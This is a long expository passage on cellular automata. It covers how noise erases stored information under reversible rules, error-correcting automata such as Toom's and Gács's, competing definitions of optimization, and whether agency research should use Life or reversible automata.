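So far, the controllers have operated in worlds where every cell follows the rule exactly. An agent that acts for a long time also has to preserve its own records and structure, and in a physical machine stray heat or radiation occasionally changes them. We can model this by flipping cells at random after every step. Under a reversible rule, every finite region then quickly loses all information about the world's initial state, but some irreversible rules can keep information forever if the noise is weak.

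### Why extra copies help so little

Suppose each cell flips with probability 1% after every step, independently of the others, and the rule itself changes nothing. After t steps, a cell is in its original state with probability

1/2 + 1/2 × 0.98^t

A single cell still holds the right bit 57% of the time after 100 steps and 50.1% of the time after 300. To make a record last longer, an agent could store the same bit in 1,000 cells and go by the majority, which is still right about 84% of the time after 171 steps. With a million cells, the majority's accuracy takes 342 steps to fall to 84%, so a thousand times as many copies add only 171 steps.

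A better plan would be to take a vote every few steps and reset the cells that disagree with the majority. But a reset erases the record of which cells were wrong, and a reversible rule has to keep that information somewhere. Clean cells could store it, but the noise affects them too.

### Taati's theorem

Taati (2021, *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything*) proved that no reversible rule can avoid this problem. The theorem covers all surjective rules, under which every configuration has at least one predecessor. Every reversible rule is surjective, and so are some irreversible ones. Life is not surjective, because it has configurations with no predecessor, called Gardens of Eden.

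The noise has to be additive. If the cells have r states, numbered from 0 to r − 1, additive noise adds a random number from 0 to r − 1 to each cell after every step, modulo r. Each of these numbers must have a fixed positive probability, and the numbers added must be independent across cells and steps. With two states, live and dead cells therefore flip with the same probability.

Under these conditions the grid approaches pure noise, in which all configurations are equally likely. Take a region of diameter n, which means that it fits into a square or cube n cells wide. On a grid with d dimensions, Taati's bound is

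difference from pure noise ≤ α e^(−βt) n^((d−1)/2)

once t is at least a log n + b. The difference is the largest gap between the probability of any event in the region and the probability of the same event under pure noise. The constants α, β, a and b depend on the rule and the noise, but not on the starting configuration. In two dimensions, making the region 100 times as wide multiplies the bound by only 10, and a fixed number of extra steps cancels that. So the region looks like pure noise after a number of steps proportional to log n.

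With noise, the probability of reaching any goal in a finite region approaches, over time, its value on a completely random grid, whatever the starting pattern. This constraint is stricter than the counting bound, which allows a pattern of *a* cells to raise that probability by a factor of up to 2^*a*.

### Why the noise wins

Flipping a cell with probability 1% has the same effect as replacing it with a fresh coin flip with probability 2%, since half of the replacements make no difference. For a finite reversible world of N two-state cells, the proof needs only this fact and some bookkeeping:

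1. The entropy of the world is at most N bits. Call the shortfall the missing entropy.
2. The rule permutes the configurations, so it leaves the missing entropy unchanged.
3. The noise removes at least 2% of the missing entropy at each step, because a fresh coin flip has the maximum entropy.
4. After t steps, at most 0.98^t × N bits are missing.

A memory of a million cells in a known state starts with its entropy a million bits below the maximum. After 1,000 steps, its entropy is at most 0.0017 bits below it, so no method of reading the memory could recover more than 0.0017 bits about how it started.

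On an infinite grid, the rule can also carry entropy out of a region, but a surjective rule can only move entropy across the region's boundary, not destroy it. Noise adds entropy throughout a large square, so it soon exceeds the loss across the boundary, and the missing entropy falls to an amount proportional to the boundary's length.

Taati removes this remainder with what he calls a bootstrap argument. He considers a huge square that contains many separate copies of the original one. The huge square's missing entropy is also at most proportional to its boundary, but the number of copies grows with its area, so each copy's share must be tiny.

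An earlier paper, *Ergodicity of some classes of cellular automata subject to noise* (2017), reached a similar conclusion, but only for starting distributions that are the same everywhere on the grid, so it did not cover a particular machine in a particular place.

### Noisy reversible circuits

The argument for finite worlds goes back to 1996, when Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues studied circuits of reversible gates in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation*. All the inputs enter at the beginning, and the bit on each wire flips with probability p at every time step. They showed that each round of noise multiplies the missing entropy by at most (1 − 2p)^2, a stronger bound than the factor of 1 − 2p used above. The missing entropy of the million-cell memory therefore falls to at most 0.0017 bits after only 500 steps.

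The size of a useful circuit must therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps. In a smaller circuit, the output is close to a coin flip, whatever the input.

Aharonov and colleagues also designed exponentially large circuits that work despite the noise. For a computation of d steps, the circuit starts with 3^d copies of each input bit. After each step, it takes a majority vote within each group of three copies and continues with only the results. It never reuses the leftover bits, which hold the information about the errors. A computation of 20 steps needs about 3.5 billion copies of each input bit.

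Taati points out that a cellular automaton can't use this method, because too few cells can influence any given cell. On a three-dimensional grid where each cell depends only on its immediate neighbours, only 41^3 = 68,921 cells can affect a given cell within 20 steps.

Reducing the noise helps much more than adding memory. At a flip rate of 1%, the bound on the missing entropy of a million cells falls to one bit after 342 steps. At a rate of one in a million, this takes about 3.5 million steps. A reversible machine with very little noise could therefore do a lot of computation before it lost the information it was using.

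### The 2026 extension

*Positive-rate PCA and IPS with stationary Bernoulli measures are rapidly forgetful* (Marcovici and Taati, 2026) extends the theorem to every random automaton that meets two conditions. First, each cell must have a positive probability of entering any state, whatever states its neighbours are in. Second, a step of the automaton must leave unchanged some distribution in which the cells are independent and identically distributed. A surjective rule with additive noise meets both conditions. It meets the second because a uniformly random configuration stays uniformly random.

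The wider class includes some noise that favours one state. Suppose that after every second update of the billiard-ball rule, each live cell dies with probability 9% and each dead cell comes to life with probability 1%. On its own, this noise leads to a random gas with one live cell in ten, because deaths (10% × 9%) then balance births (90% × 1%). The billiard-ball rule conserves the number of live cells, so it leaves such a gas unchanged. By the new theorem, every finite region converges exponentially fast to this gas, whatever its starting state.

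The new proof is also shorter. It compares a region after a step with the larger region that could have influenced it. The smaller region's missing entropy, now measured relative to the unchanging distribution, is at most a fixed fraction of the larger region's missing entropy one step earlier. That fraction is 0.98 when the flip rate is 1%.

For example, if cells depend only on their immediate neighbours, the cells that could have influenced a 100-by-100 square over 1,000 steps form a square 2,100 cells wide. That square has 4.41 million cells, so at most 4.41 million × 0.98^1,000, or about 0.007 bits, are missing at the end. This bound tends to zero as t grows, because 0.98^t shrinks exponentially and the number of cells grows only as a power of t.

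Marcovici and Taati prove the same result for cells that update one by one at random moments. They also show that in two or more dimensions, no algorithm can decide whether a given random automaton of this kind meets the second condition.

### Toom's lopsided vote

A rule that can preserve a record under additive noise must therefore be irreversible, but it must also erase errors without erasing the record. A rule that makes every cell dead is irreversible, but it erases both. Life is also irreversible, and *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) describes automata such as Life as generally vulnerable to noise.

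Suppose a grid stores one bit by being either almost entirely live or almost entirely dead. Noise occasionally creates an island of cells in the wrong state, which the rule has to remove. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (Gács, 2023) explains why the obvious method, a majority vote among neighbours, doesn't work well. On a row of cells, a vote among three neighbours treats both sides of a boundary alike, so the island's ends move at random and it may grow as easily as shrink. On a square grid, a vote among a cell and its four nearest neighbours leaves a square island unchanged. If the noise favours the island's state, large islands grow.

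In the 1970s the mathematician Andrei Toom found that a lopsided vote works. Each cell takes the majority state among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Here is what happens to an island of nine live cells when there is no further noise:

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4    step 5

# # #     # # .     # . .     . . .     . . .     . . .
# # #     # # #     # # .     # . .     . . .     . . .
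# # #     # # #     # # #     # # .     # . .     . . .
```

In the first step only the north-eastern corner dies, because its northern and eastern neighbours are both dead. The cells to its west and south then also have dead northern and eastern neighbours, so they die next. A square island w cells wide disappears in 2w − 1 steps.

Under this rule, extra live cells never cause a cell to die, so starting with fewer live cells can't make the island last longer. All 2^9 = 512 fillings of the three-by-three square therefore lead to an empty grid within five steps. If the fillings are equally likely, the rule erases 9 bits, and no trace remains on the grid of which cells the noise had flipped. The rule treats live and dead cells alike, so it also removes dead islands from a live grid.

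According to Gács, a large island shrinks at a constant speed, and weak noise can slow the shrinking but not reverse it, even if the noise is biased towards the island. Toom proved that an infinite grid keeps its bit forever if the noise is weak enough.

We still don't know exactly how weak the noise has to be. In the standard test, the grid starts fully live and noise sets each cell to dead with probability p at every step. Swart, Szabó and Toninelli (2025) proved in *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours* that the live cells never die out if p is below 1/12,000. Their simulations put the true threshold at about 5.3%. Hartarsky and Szabó (2022) give an upper limit of 24.52% for the threshold in *Subcritical bootstrap percolation via Toom contours*.

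Under Toom's rule too, noise eventually erases the information stored in a finite grid by flipping enough cells at once. But the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the grid, while for a reversible rule it grows only logarithmically.

### Reliable computers made of unreliable cells

In 1988, Peter Gács and John Reif used Toom's rule to build a three-dimensional automaton that can run any one-dimensional automaton reliably. Each cell of the original becomes a plane of copies. At every step, each copy first applies Toom's majority vote within its plane, then applies the original rule using the matching copies in the neighbouring planes.

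*A new version of Toom's proof* (Gács, 2021) requires the error rate ε to be below about one in 3.5 trillion. On infinite planes, the probability that a given cell is wrong is then at most 96ε, however long the computation has run.

The problem is much harder in one dimension, where a vote like Toom's is not possible. Researchers conjectured that every noisy one-dimensional automaton in which all transitions are possible must eventually lose all information about its initial state. Gács disproved this in 1986 and later gave a more general construction in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*. Cells form blocks, and each block simulates one cell of a second, more reliable automaton. Blocks of those simulated cells simulate a third automaton, and so on without end.

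A block can repair isolated errors, so a simulated cell fails only if at least two errors occur close together. An error rate of ε at one level therefore becomes roughly ε^2 at the next. A rate of one in a thousand would become one in a million, then one in a trillion.

The blocks are made of unreliable cells, so the automaton must constantly repair its own organization. According to *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata* (2021), one of the main difficulties is that a long run of errors can look like a valid part of the structure.

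### Where reversible worlds can still keep order

Taati's theorem implies that a rule must have Gardens of Eden to preserve any information about its initial state forever under additive noise. Irreversible rules without Gardens of Eden lose this information as fast as reversible ones. Taati leaves open how much irreversibility is needed to preserve information at a given noise level.

A reversible world can imitate the necessary erasure if it has a continuing supply of clean cells. Toffoli's stack of layers, for example, could run Toom's rule in its working layer while blank record bits arrive from below. But if the noise affects the whole stack, the blank bits pick up errors before they reach the working layer. If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping at each step, a blank bit that arrives after 100 steps has a 43% chance of being wrong, and each wrong bit flips a cell in the working layer.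 A stock of clean cells prepared at the start is therefore not enough, however large.

Fresh cells from a source that the noise doesn't reach would solve this problem. Aharonov and colleagues note that reversible circuits regain their full power if known bits can enter at any time. The entropy must also have a way out. Gács remarks that nobody could build a three-dimensional error-correcting automaton of unlimited size in physical space, because every cell would steadily give off heat and need its own route for removing it.

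Noise itself can sometimes supply clean cells. If live cells often die and dead cells rarely come to life, a cell left alone will probably end up dead, which makes it nearly clean. The 2026 theorem implies that this can't preserve a memory under the billiard-ball rule, but the theorem may not cover rules that don't conserve the number of live cells.

*Quantum Refrigerator* (2013) found a large difference of this kind for quantum computers that receive no fresh quantum bits. If the noise randomizes the bits completely, computation can last only for a time logarithmic in the number of bits. Under amplitude damping, which makes the bits decay towards a fixed state, it can last for an exponentially long time. This result is about circuits, so it doesn't settle what a reversible automaton could do.

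Taati's theorem also assumes that the noise affects every cell. If noise affects only the cells outside a wall, the walled device in the billiard-ball world keeps running forever, because nothing outside can change the wall. Taati asks whether a reversible computer could run reliably for a long time if it worked on only a few cells at each step and only those cells had significant noise. The theorem doesn't apply when there is no noise, though something drifting in from unknown surroundings may still destroy a pattern.

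## Which definitions of optimization still work in a reversible world?

Even without noise, whether the builders of a house count as optimizing in a reversible world depends on the definition. A definition should also give sensible verdicts on processes that have no obvious optimizer or no lasting result. Three cases are useful tests:

- In Schaeffer's automaton, a random two-by-two square empties itself in two steps if the cells around it are empty.
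- A gate sets a random target bit to 0 by swapping it with a clean bit, and a step later the same gate swaps them back.
- A random grid in the Game of Life settles into sparse debris.

### Lower entropy of the whole world

Under the simplest definition, a process is optimization if it lowers the entropy of the probability distribution over configurations of the whole world. This is too broad for Life, where a settling grid loses at least 0.81 bits of entropy per cell without any agent. Under a reversible rule, neither the builders nor a gas can meet the definition, because the rule only permutes the configurations and so leaves the entropy unchanged.

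This definition could instead use coarse-grained entropy, which can fall for a whole reversible world. On the Kac ring, it falls if the balls reverse direction after ten steps. But whether it falls depends on which features of the world the summary keeps, so the definition would have to specify them. It is simpler to pick a region and consider only its entropy.

### Lower entropy of one region

For a region R and a later step t, the definition becomes

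H(R at step t) < H(R at the start)

Daniel C considers this version possible under reversible laws. The builders satisfy it in both kinds of world, but so do all three test cases. Entropy falls from 4 bits to 0 for the square, from 1 bit per cell to at most 0.19 for the Life grid, and from 1 bit to 0 for the target bit. The target bit's entropy returns to 1 bit a step later, so whether the swap satisfies the definition depends on t. One remedy is to require low entropy over several steps.

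One can accept the verdict for the two cases without an agent. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimizing system. Adding a robot that wants the ball at the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot could lift the ball over a barrier. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree.

But the definition also leaves out work that most people would count as optimization. Suppose the house is finished, a prowler moves one beam each night, and the builders put it back each morning. The beams are in a known arrangement every evening, so their entropy doesn't fall from one evening to the next. We can see the builders' contribution only by comparing this with what would have happened without them.

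### Lower entropy than without the agent

We can measure that contribution directly:

entropy removed = H(R at step t without the agent) − H(R at step t with the agent)

After one night, the builders have removed the 7.2 bits that the prowler added. The settling debris gets no credit, since it settles anyway.

However, Filan's bottle cap now counts as an optimizer, because without it the water could end up in many more places. One can reply that the formula measures what a thing contributes, whether or not it is an agent, and the cap does contribute.

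A more serious difficulty is deciding what "without the agent" means in a cellular automaton. The agent is a pattern of cells, so removing it means putting other cells in its place. In Schaeffer's automaton, for example, we can treat the ring of 32 empty cells around the random square as the agent. If we replace them with other empty cells, nothing changes, so the agent has removed no entropy. A reversible rule keeps a completely random area random, so if we replace them with random cells, the square still has 4 bits of entropy after two steps, and by this comparison the agent has removed 4 bits.

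Neither answer is wrong, since clean cells are a resource. But a figure for the entropy removed is incomplete without a description of the replacement. Conservation laws also complicate the choice of replacement. If the rule conserves live cells, deleting an agent made of 100 live cells gives a world that the original could never have turned into.

### Ranking the outcome

Yudkowsky scores a single outcome by the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high, so the score doesn't require entropy to fall or the rule to be of a particular kind. It can still mislead in Life. Suppose someone wants a grid to be empty, and it starts empty except for a randomly filled two-by-two square. Only one of the 16 fillings is empty, so an empty grid scores log2 16 = 4 bits, even though Life empties the grid from 11 of the 16 starts without any intervention.

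Yudkowsky intends the score to be relative to the probabilities "in the absence of optimization", which need not be equal. If the baseline is what Life does by itself, the empty grid has a probability of 11/16 and scores only 0.54 bits.

Plain counting is better justified under a reversible rule, because a completely random world stays random. A score of 20 bits would occur in fewer than one in a million random starts, so it is good evidence that the start was special, though not necessarily evidence of an agent. With empty surroundings, the self-emptying square also scores 4 bits by counting.

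Optimization can be possible in a reversible world even if preferences cover everything, including waste heat, although Yudkowsky says the second law would prohibit it. Consider a world with 16 configurations, ranked from 1 (best) to 16 (worst), and a rule that takes each configuration to the next better one and the best back to the worst. The rule is reversible, and the ranking covers every detail of the world. If the world starts in one of the four worst configurations, it is in one of the four best after 12 steps. Its score rises from at most 0.3 bits to at least 2, while its entropy stays at 2 bits.

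So the score can rise without moving any entropy into parts of the world that nobody cares about. The expected score could not rise from a completely random start, though. The improvement is also temporary, because four steps later the world is back among the four worst states.

Scoring a whole history is harder. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* points out that a ranking doesn't let us add up scores over time, so we can only pick out a value such as the minimum, median or maximum. If the target bit in the swap starts at 1 and should be 0, its values over three steps are bad, good and bad. This history is a complete success if we use the maximum, but a complete failure if we use the minimum or median. Numbering the ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on would allow sums, but the post calls this an unjustified hack.

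### A broad basin and a small target

Flint requires a system to move from anywhere in a large basin of attraction to a small set of targets, despite perturbations. If the basin and the targets are sets of configurations of the whole world, Life has many such systems. A random 512-by-512 grid is one. It can start in almost any of its 2^262,144 configurations, but only about 2^49,300 of these are as sparse as settled debris or sparser. If someone flips a few cells afterwards, the grid settles again.

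*Defining optimization* discusses this problem under the name "attractors as boring optimization". Most definitions count any system that falls into an attractor as optimization, but people are usually interested in optimization because it is unusual, surprising or impressive. Dovetail, a group that studies the foundations of agency, treats agents as a special type of optimization process, so a ball rolling into a valley or a settling grid can be optimization without being agency.

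No such system can exist under a reversible rule, because different starting states always lead to different end states. The target set must therefore be at least as large as the basin, or at least 99% as large if 1% of the starting states may fail to reach it.

Flint comes close to this conclusion when he considers the universe as a whole. The universe evolves towards maximum entropy, but if its target is the maximum-entropy configurations, the target makes up almost all of the basin. He therefore concludes that the universe is not an optimizing system, or is at best an extremely weak one.

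The best reply is that Flint's own examples concern only part of the configuration. He writes that "some part of the universe" moves towards the target, and notes that a ball in a valley converges in some respects but not in others. In the house example, the target is an arrangement of beams, whatever has happened to the air. On this reading, the definition works under a reversible rule, provided the rest of the world can absorb the entropy.

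This limits how many perturbations the system can withstand. If the builders always restore the same arrangement, the rest of the chamber has to absorb the 7.2 bits that each of the prowler's visits adds. If it has room for only 1,000 more bits, it can absorb 138 visits. Life has no such limit, and an isolated block can recover from the loss of one cell any number of times.

In a finite reversible world, Flint's definition needs a time limit T, which he offers as a minor refinement. Without it, the definition fails because a system that enters the target from outside eventually leaves it, even if nobody disturbs it. Whether the swap succeeds also depends on T, since it succeeds if T is one step and fails if T is two.

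### Aiming the same machinery at another target

The self-emptying square meets this regional version of Flint's definition, since all 16 fillings lead to an empty square. Flint's notion of retargetability can separate it from the builders. A system is retargetable if some microscopic change would give it another target but leave it an optimizing system. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot put a vase somewhere else. No comparable change makes a ball roll to a different place in its valley. A tree is in between, because giving its leaves another shape would require changing the genes in all its cells at once.

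Flint uses retargetability to grade optimizing systems but does not require it. Requiring it would exclude the settling grid, because flipping a few cells only changes where the debris lies.

Requiring retargetability does not exclude the self-emptying square. A particle placed at an outer corner of the six-by-six area around the square is next to the square after one step and inside it after two. If the square already had a particle in that place, the two trade places. We can therefore make the square end up with any of the 16 patterns, whatever it contained before, by choosing which of the four corners to fill. The process swaps the contents of the square and the four corners, and any swap is retargetable in this sense.

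A stricter requirement, that a small edit can cause a large change in the target, distinguishes the robot from a swap. Changing the result of a swap requires editing as many cells as one wants to change in the target, whereas changing only a few bits in the robot's memory can make it move a vase of trillions of trillions of atoms. Choosing among m targets takes at least log2 m bits, so no machine can be steered to every possible pattern by such small edits. But a machine that can draw either stripes or a chequerboard on a million cells needs only a one-bit switch.

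Reversible rules allow such machines. Here is a minimal one for a single random bit X, with an instruction bit G and a clean bit C = 0:

```
swap X and C
if G is 1, flip X
```

X now equals G, and C holds the old value of X. G hasn't changed, so the agent can reuse it in further runs, but each run needs a new clean bit. If the agent runs the machine again without replacing C, X becomes random again. A machine in Life could do the same job without using up clean cells.

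A drawback of retargetability is that a small change can also redirect a machine by accident. Flint points out that flipping one sign in the robot's code could make it put the ball at the highest point instead of the lowest.

### The long run in a finite world

In a comment under his post on reversible automata, Altair argued that a finite reversible world allows no long-term optimization because it visits all accessible states equally often. The premise is correct, since each state lies on a cycle and the world visits every state on that cycle once per pass through the cycle.

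A reversible rule permutes the states, so the number of starts that put the system in the target set at any given step equals the number of states in that set. If the set contains a quarter of all states, the system spends a quarter of its time there, averaged over all starts.

But another commenter objected that an optimizer can choose among starting states, and different starts can lie on very different cycles. Suppose a world has 16 states, four of which are targets:

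| | States | Targets | Share of time in the target set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cycle | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Long cycle | 12 | 1 | 8.3% |

The average over all 16 starts is still 25%, but an agent that can choose the start can permanently triple that share by picking one on the short cycle. So Altair's premise does not rule out influencing the long run.

His conclusion holds if optimization means, more narrowly, that the world moves into the target set and stays there. On any cycle, the world leaves the target set as often as it enters. It can stay there forever only if every state on the cycle is a target, and then it was there from the start, like the water in the capped bottle. The commenter's agent chooses a good cycle, but the world doesn't converge on anything as it goes around that cycle.

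Neither point constrains shorter periods much. On a cycle of 2^100 states where only one in 2^40 is a target, the world still spends 2^60 steps (more than a billion billion) in the target set each time around. These steps could all come in one unbroken run, so a house could stand for that long before the world returned to its starting state.

### Whose probabilities?

All the definitions based on Shannon's formula require a probability distribution over starting states. Someone with a delivery note that lists where every beam lies would assign the starting arrangement zero entropy, so by their calculation the builders don't reduce entropy at all. Without the note, they would calculate a reduction of at least 35 bits.

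Daniel C finds this dependence troubling. The number of free bits in the memory of a Maxwell's demon limits how much more gas the demon can sort. That is a physical fact about the memory, and it shouldn't change when an onlooker's beliefs change. He proposes replacing Shannon's formula with algorithmic entropy, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of the state. Every individual state has an algorithmic entropy, so no probability distribution is necessary.

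A region of 1,000 dead cells has low algorithmic entropy because a short program can print 1,000 zeros. A random region of the same size almost always has an algorithmic entropy of about 1,000 bits. There are fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so they can print fewer than one in 1,024 of the region's 2^1,000 possible patterns. So if a machine clears one particular random region, the region's algorithmic entropy almost certainly falls by nearly 1,000 bits, whatever anyone knew about the region's contents.

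The measure needs an adjustment if the goal is complicated. Suppose the machine has to reproduce a blueprint that someone made by flipping 1,000 coins. The finished region is as hard to describe as the random region the machine started with, so its algorithmic entropy doesn't fall. Ebtekar and Hutter define a conditional version, in which the program can use side information that doesn't count toward its length. Given the blueprint, the region takes about 1,000 bits to describe before the machine runs and only a few bits afterward.

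Ebtekar and Hutter, who build on a definition by Gács, add log2 π(x) to the program's length when a coarse-grained state x contains π(x) exact states. They find that algorithmic and Shannon entropy roughly agree if the distribution has a short description, most of its states have about the same improbability, and the actual state is one of these typical states. A gas in equilibrium meets all three conditions. They also give examples in which each condition fails:

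- If an observer knows a complicated state exactly, its Shannon entropy is zero, which suggests that clearing it is free. But the observer's knowledge has to be stored in some physical memory, and the calculation leaves that memory out.
- If a robot flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery, a calculation with Shannon entropy predicts about half a charge of work. In fact the robot can do a full charge or none, and algorithmic entropy distinguishes the two.
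- If a state has a pattern that the assumed distribution misses, a compression program can extract more work from it than the Shannon calculation allows. It would then seem to break the second law.

Daniel C uses the first point to explain why beliefs seemed to matter. When an observer learns what is in the demon's memory, the observer's brain then shares information with that memory, which could help clear it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adds that if the contents were random, they would fill up the observer's own memory, which then takes energy to erase. The person with the delivery note is in the same position, because the note that makes it possible to clear 40 bits is itself a physical object holding 40 bits.

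### What the shortest program changes

The definition that requires the whole world's entropy to fall still fails in a reversible world if we use algorithmic entropy. Under a reversible rule, a program for the configuration at step t, plus the number t and a fixed program for the reversed rule, is enough to compute the starting configuration. So the entropy can fall by at most the length of a description of t, plus a constant. Ebtekar and Hutter give a bound by which a million steps take about 29 bits to describe, apart from another constant. In Life, which isn't reversible, the entropy of a random 512-by-512 grid can fall from about 262,000 bits to fewer than 50,000.

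The same argument works in the other direction, so the entropy of the exact state can hardly rise either. If a reversible automaton turns a simple pattern into a random-looking one after a million steps, a short program can still print the result by starting from the simple pattern and simulating those steps. Ebtekar and Hutter therefore consider exact states unsuitable for thermodynamics and work with coarse-grained ones. A theory of optimization faces the further problem that the shortest program may take extremely long to run, so a region can have low algorithmic entropy even though no agent could find its hidden order in time to use it.

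The length of the shortest program also depends on the computer. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) states the standard result that changing the computer changes the length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. This holds because one can always put an interpreter for the old computer in front of the program. Ebtekar and Hutter consider a pessimistic case in which the interpreter is 12 gibibytes long, or about 100 billion bits. In thermodynamic units this is less than 10^(−12) joules per kelvin, which is negligible for anything large enough to see.

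That answer works for gases but not for small automata. An allowance of 100 billion bits, or even a few thousand, makes it meaningless to say that a two-by-two square lost 3.1 bits. Shannon's formula, or plain counting, is better there. More seriously, someone could choose a computer with a particular messy state built in, which would give that state a very short program. Ebtekar and Hutter respond that a realistic computer has a microscopic control head, too small to hide much data. They hope to make this argument rigorous in future work.

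### Why an uncomputable measure may be the right one

No program can compute algorithmic entropy in general. The length of any program that prints a state is an upper limit on that state's algorithmic entropy, but no method can prove a large lower limit for a particular state. If one could, a short program could use it to search for a state that provably needs a million bits and print the first one it found. That program would describe the state in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

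Ebtekar and Hutter argue that this apparent defect is necessary for a second law. Suppose we used some other measure, for which large lower limits were computable. A short program p could then find and print a state x with a high value. If a memory contains x, a reversible machine can clear it in three stages:

1. It runs p to make a second copy of x, keeping a record of the computation.
2. It uses the copy to clear the original, as an XOR gate does with a matching bit.
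3. It runs p backwards, which clears the copy and the record.

Only p is left. The measure has dropped from a high value to almost zero without any entropy moving elsewhere, so it does not obey a second law. Algorithmic entropy avoids this problem because x, which p describes, had low algorithmic entropy from the start.

So nobody can prove that a particular region was disordered before an agent tidied it. If an experimenter filled the region using coin flips, it was almost certainly disordered, but this reintroduces probabilities. They now describe how the experimenter prepared the region rather than what an observer believes.

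The table compares the definitions in both kinds of world and on the test cases. For the swap, it shows each definition's result after one step, before the gate undoes the change.

| Definition | In Life | Under a reversible rule | Self-emptying square | Swap | Settling debris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower entropy of the whole world | Often met without an agent | Impossible | No | No | Yes |
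| Lower entropy of one region | Possible | Possible, with clean cells or shared information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lower entropy than without the agent | Possible | Possible, but depends on what replaces the agent | Not if empty cells are the baseline | Yes, if the bit would otherwise stay random | No |
| Yudkowsky's ranking, by counting | High scores can be common | High scores are rare from random starts | 4 bits | 1 bit | High, if the goal is a sparse grid |
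| Flint's definition, whole state | Possible | Impossible | No | No | Yes |
| Flint's definition, one region | Possible | Possible for a limited time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retargetable by a small edit | Possible | Possible, with clean cells for each run | Only cell by cell | Only cell by cell | No |
| Lower algorithmic entropy of one region | Possible | Possible, with clean cells or shared information | Yes, for large squares | Yes, for many bits | Yes |

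## Should theories of agency be tested in Life or in a reversible automaton?

Flint's definition of optimization, applied to whole configurations, works in the Game of Life but fails under every reversible rule. Someone who tested it only in Life, which is the usual choice, would not notice the problem. In *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research*, Altair lists six cases in which AI alignment researchers used Life, from Flint's post to SafeLife, a set of safety tests for reinforcement learning. He recommends more work with reversible rules.

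### Altair's argument

Altair grants that Life is a good miniature world. Its rule is simple and deterministic, influences spread at a limited speed, patterns can carry out any computation, and any agent has to be part of the grid. His argument for reversible rules goes roughly as follows:

1. Our universe appears to have a reversible rule, at least to an extremely good approximation.
2. Life has oddities that the real world lacks, such as objects that vanish without a trace, and conclusions drawn from Life may depend on them.
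3. Research with reversible rules might therefore lead to more accurate conclusions about optimization and agency in our universe.

Flint's smiley face supports the second step, since a counting argument rules it out under a reversible rule, while the question is still open in Life. The third step needs a qualification because reversible rules differ so much. Some patterns are indestructible under the Single Rotation Rule, and every finite pattern flies apart under Schaeffer's rule, but ordinary matter behaves in neither way. Results that follow from reversibility alone, such as the counting bound, should therefore carry over to physics, but results about which machines work in Critters may not.

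Altair also gives a practical reason. Reversibility makes some facts easy to prove, such as the fact that colliding spaceships can't vanish. A commenter who had spent time with reversible automata agreed, and praised them for showing how provable large-scale properties can come from small-scale ones.

### Why imitate physics at all?

The first commenter on the post asked why a resemblance to physics should matter for research on agency. Altair answered that he mainly wants to understand optimization and find out which kinds are possible under which constraints. On this view, reversibility is worth studying even if our universe turns out not to be reversible. But researchers also have a reason to keep using Life, because they need an irreversible world for comparison to tell what effect reversibility has.

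Life also has advantages. In a forum discussion of why people talk about Life so much more than Critters, one answer was that Life's simpler rule makes it a better example of complexity emerging from simple rules. This is a weak objection to reversible rules in general, because the Single Rotation Rule changes only one kind of block. Life's catalogue of patterns is a bigger advantage. Dave Greene's 2013 replicator came after enthusiasts had spent four decades collecting guns, eaters and other parts.

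Many rules besides Life allow replicators, though. Yin (2026), in *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, tested all 262,144 neighbour-counting rules of Life's type and found that patterns multiply under 20,152 of them. An estimated 1.56% of all the rules, or about 4,100, pass a stricter test that checks whether one copy causes the next. The rules with replicators also come closer to conserving the number of live cells than the others. This fits Altair's view that conservation makes structures more robust, but it is only a correlation.

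### The missing relativity

Another commenter wanted a test world with relativity, so that the same object could travel at different velocities. In physics, any possible sequence of events can also happen while everything drifts steadily to the right. Cellular automata generally don't allow this. Suppose we take a history of Life containing only a two-by-two block, and shift the picture one cell to the right at step 1, two cells at step 2, and so on. The block then slides across the grid, which breaks Life's rule. Critters has the same limitation, since its glider has only one speed.

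Altair replied that special relativity hardly matters at everyday speeds, whereas reversible laws are evident in everyday life. The commenter pointed out that Galileo's simpler form of relativity does hold at everyday speeds, and doubted that any grid could combine exact relativity with a speed limit. A third participant noted that physicists assign velocities to disturbances in solids, even though solids also lack the symmetry of relativity.

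A pattern in an automaton can have a velocity, but a builder can't simply push a block. This doesn't affect the entropy results, because the counting arguments don't use velocity, but it could matter a great deal to a theory of how agents carry, throw or avoid things.

### Agents as open systems

A more serious objection is that physical agents are open systems. A living thing takes in ordered material and gets rid of disorder, so its state may follow an irreversible law even though the underlying physical laws are reversible. If so, an irreversible rule like Life's could fairly summarize an agent's situation.

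Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, describes the physics behind this objection. She equates goal-directed behavior with a fall in the entropy of an open subsystem. When a cell copies its DNA, for instance, the building blocks start scattered through the fluid and end up in a fixed order. Information about where they started passes into the shapes of nearby enzymes. The cell has to restore the enzymes before it can use them again, so the information moves on and eventually leaves the cell as heat and small molecules. Samengo concludes that an agent that repeatedly reaches its goal needs a metabolism, even if it isn't alive.

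The objection is partly right, since the working layer of Toffoli's stack behaves exactly like Life. But that layer's records have to be stored somewhere. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* proves that, under a strict definition of simulation, no reversible automaton can simulate every irreversible one from all starting configurations. The proof uses a rule that empties the whole grid in one step. This rule would make all the simulated configurations identical, but the reversible automaton has to keep their encodings different.

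However, a model based on Life leaves out metabolism, since Life's rule doesn't require an agent that tidies up to have supplies or an outlet for waste. It also hides the importance of the agent's border. Samengo argues that a complete description of a reversible world contains no goal-directed behavior, because its entropy never changes. Such behavior appears only when an observer draws a border around part of the world. Cell division, for example, seems productive because we don't count the waste products as part of the cell. This argument fails in Life, where a settling grid loses entropy even if the border encloses everything.

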